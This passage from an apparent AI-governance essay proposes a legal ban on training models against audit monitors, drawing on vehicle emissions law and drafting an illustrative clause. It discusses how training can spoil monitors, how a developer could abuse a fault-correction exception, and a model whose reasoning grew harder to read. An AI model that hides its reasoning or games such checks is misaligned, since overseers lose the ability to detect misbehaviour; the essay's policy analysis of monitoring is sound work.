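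Another difference is that vehicle law forbids a product with a certain property, while a ban on training against monitors forbids a way of making a product. An inspector can examine a car years after it was made, but probably can't tell from a model's final weights which scores influenced its training. The AI ban therefore depends much more on records kept during training.

US vehicle law does offer a model for those records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a manufacturer seeking approval had to describe every auxiliary emission control device in detail, including the harmless ones, and justify each one that made the controls less effective. If the regulator investigates a car's design, the Code requires the manufacturer to show that the design doesn't weaken the controls unnecessarily. An AI developer could likewise describe every route by which audit verdicts reach the people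 and programs that train its models. If a route looked suspicious, the developer would have to show that the verdicts hadn't shaped the model in a forbidden way.

### A combined clause

The list gives developers the clearest rules, and the information-flow clause covers methods that nobody has listed yet. A clause could combine the two, with exceptions for necessary work and a duty to report what neither forbids.

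> *Combined clause (illustration)*
>
> 1. A developer shall not use an audit monitor, or anything derived from it, to
>    (a) compute a gradient, alter activations during training or edit weights;
>    (b) set how strongly training reinforces or discourages an attempt;
>    (c) choose, weight, label or rewrite training samples; or
>    (d) rank checkpoints, hyperparameters or training recipes.
> 2. A developer shall not knowingly let a grader or rater read a model's reasoning if the resulting score trains the model.
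> 3. A developer shall not use an audit monitor's verdict in any other way to change or select weights, except to stop a run, reject a model or correct a fault that the developer has identified and described. The developer shall log each such use.
> 4. A developer shall scan its training for exposure of reasoning to graders and report what it finds. It shall also report changes in architecture, length penalties and the use of model-written data. Each report shall give the audit monitor's recall and false-alarm rate before and after the exposure or change.

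This clause forbids five of the ten cases: the probe term, the monitor score in the reward, filtering, training on best-of-n samples, and ranking the 20 checkpoints. Developers could still repair flagged environments and retrain after a failed audit, as long as they logged the fault and the remedy. They could also keep training on outputs and using rejection sampling in deployment.

Accidental grading would become a breach if the developer failed to scan for it, failed to report it or let it continue after finding it. Euro 7 similarly requires a manufacturer that learns a vehicle doesn't comply to immediately correct the problem and inform the authority that approved the vehicle.

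Paragraph 2 would still need exemptions for code that only removes the reasoning before grading and for information rewards like Bakker and Anwar's.

The exception for correcting faults is the easiest part to abuse. A developer could describe a new fault after each failed audit and retrain until the model passed, so the inspector should use a reserved monitor to test any model with a history of such corrections. The first paragraph still leaves the problem of deciding when one monitor derives from another.

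The strongest objection to the combined clause is that it has a definite drawback and may not keep the monitor reliable. The clause keeps the audit monitor out of training, even though it may be the best detector available. In the filtering example, 100,000 of the million episodes are bad. Suppose the audit monitor would catch 95% of the bad ones, while the developer's own monitor catches 80% with the same rate of false alarms. Filtering with the weaker monitor leaves 20,000 bad episodes in the training data instead of 5,000, so 2.3% of the data is bad instead of 0.58%. The resulting model may misbehave more often than one trained on data filtered by the audit monitor.

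In return, the inspector is supposed to get a monitor that still works. But Astra's less revealing reasoning suggests that a developer could bear the full burden of the ban and still produce a model that the inspector can't read. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capabilities must not make AI less scrutable. By that standard, a model that nobody can monitor is unacceptable even if its developer never trained against a monitor.

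The best reply is to attach a consequence to the measurements in paragraph 4. If recall has fallen too far, the developer would not have broken the law, but the inspector would stop accepting a pass from that monitor and would require other evidence that the model is safe. The developer would then lose the benefit of a spoiled monitor without the inspector having to prove what spoiled it. This doesn't remove the disadvantage of training with a weaker monitor. Whether that disadvantage is worth accepting depends on how well a monitor still works after ordinary training if developers leave it alone.
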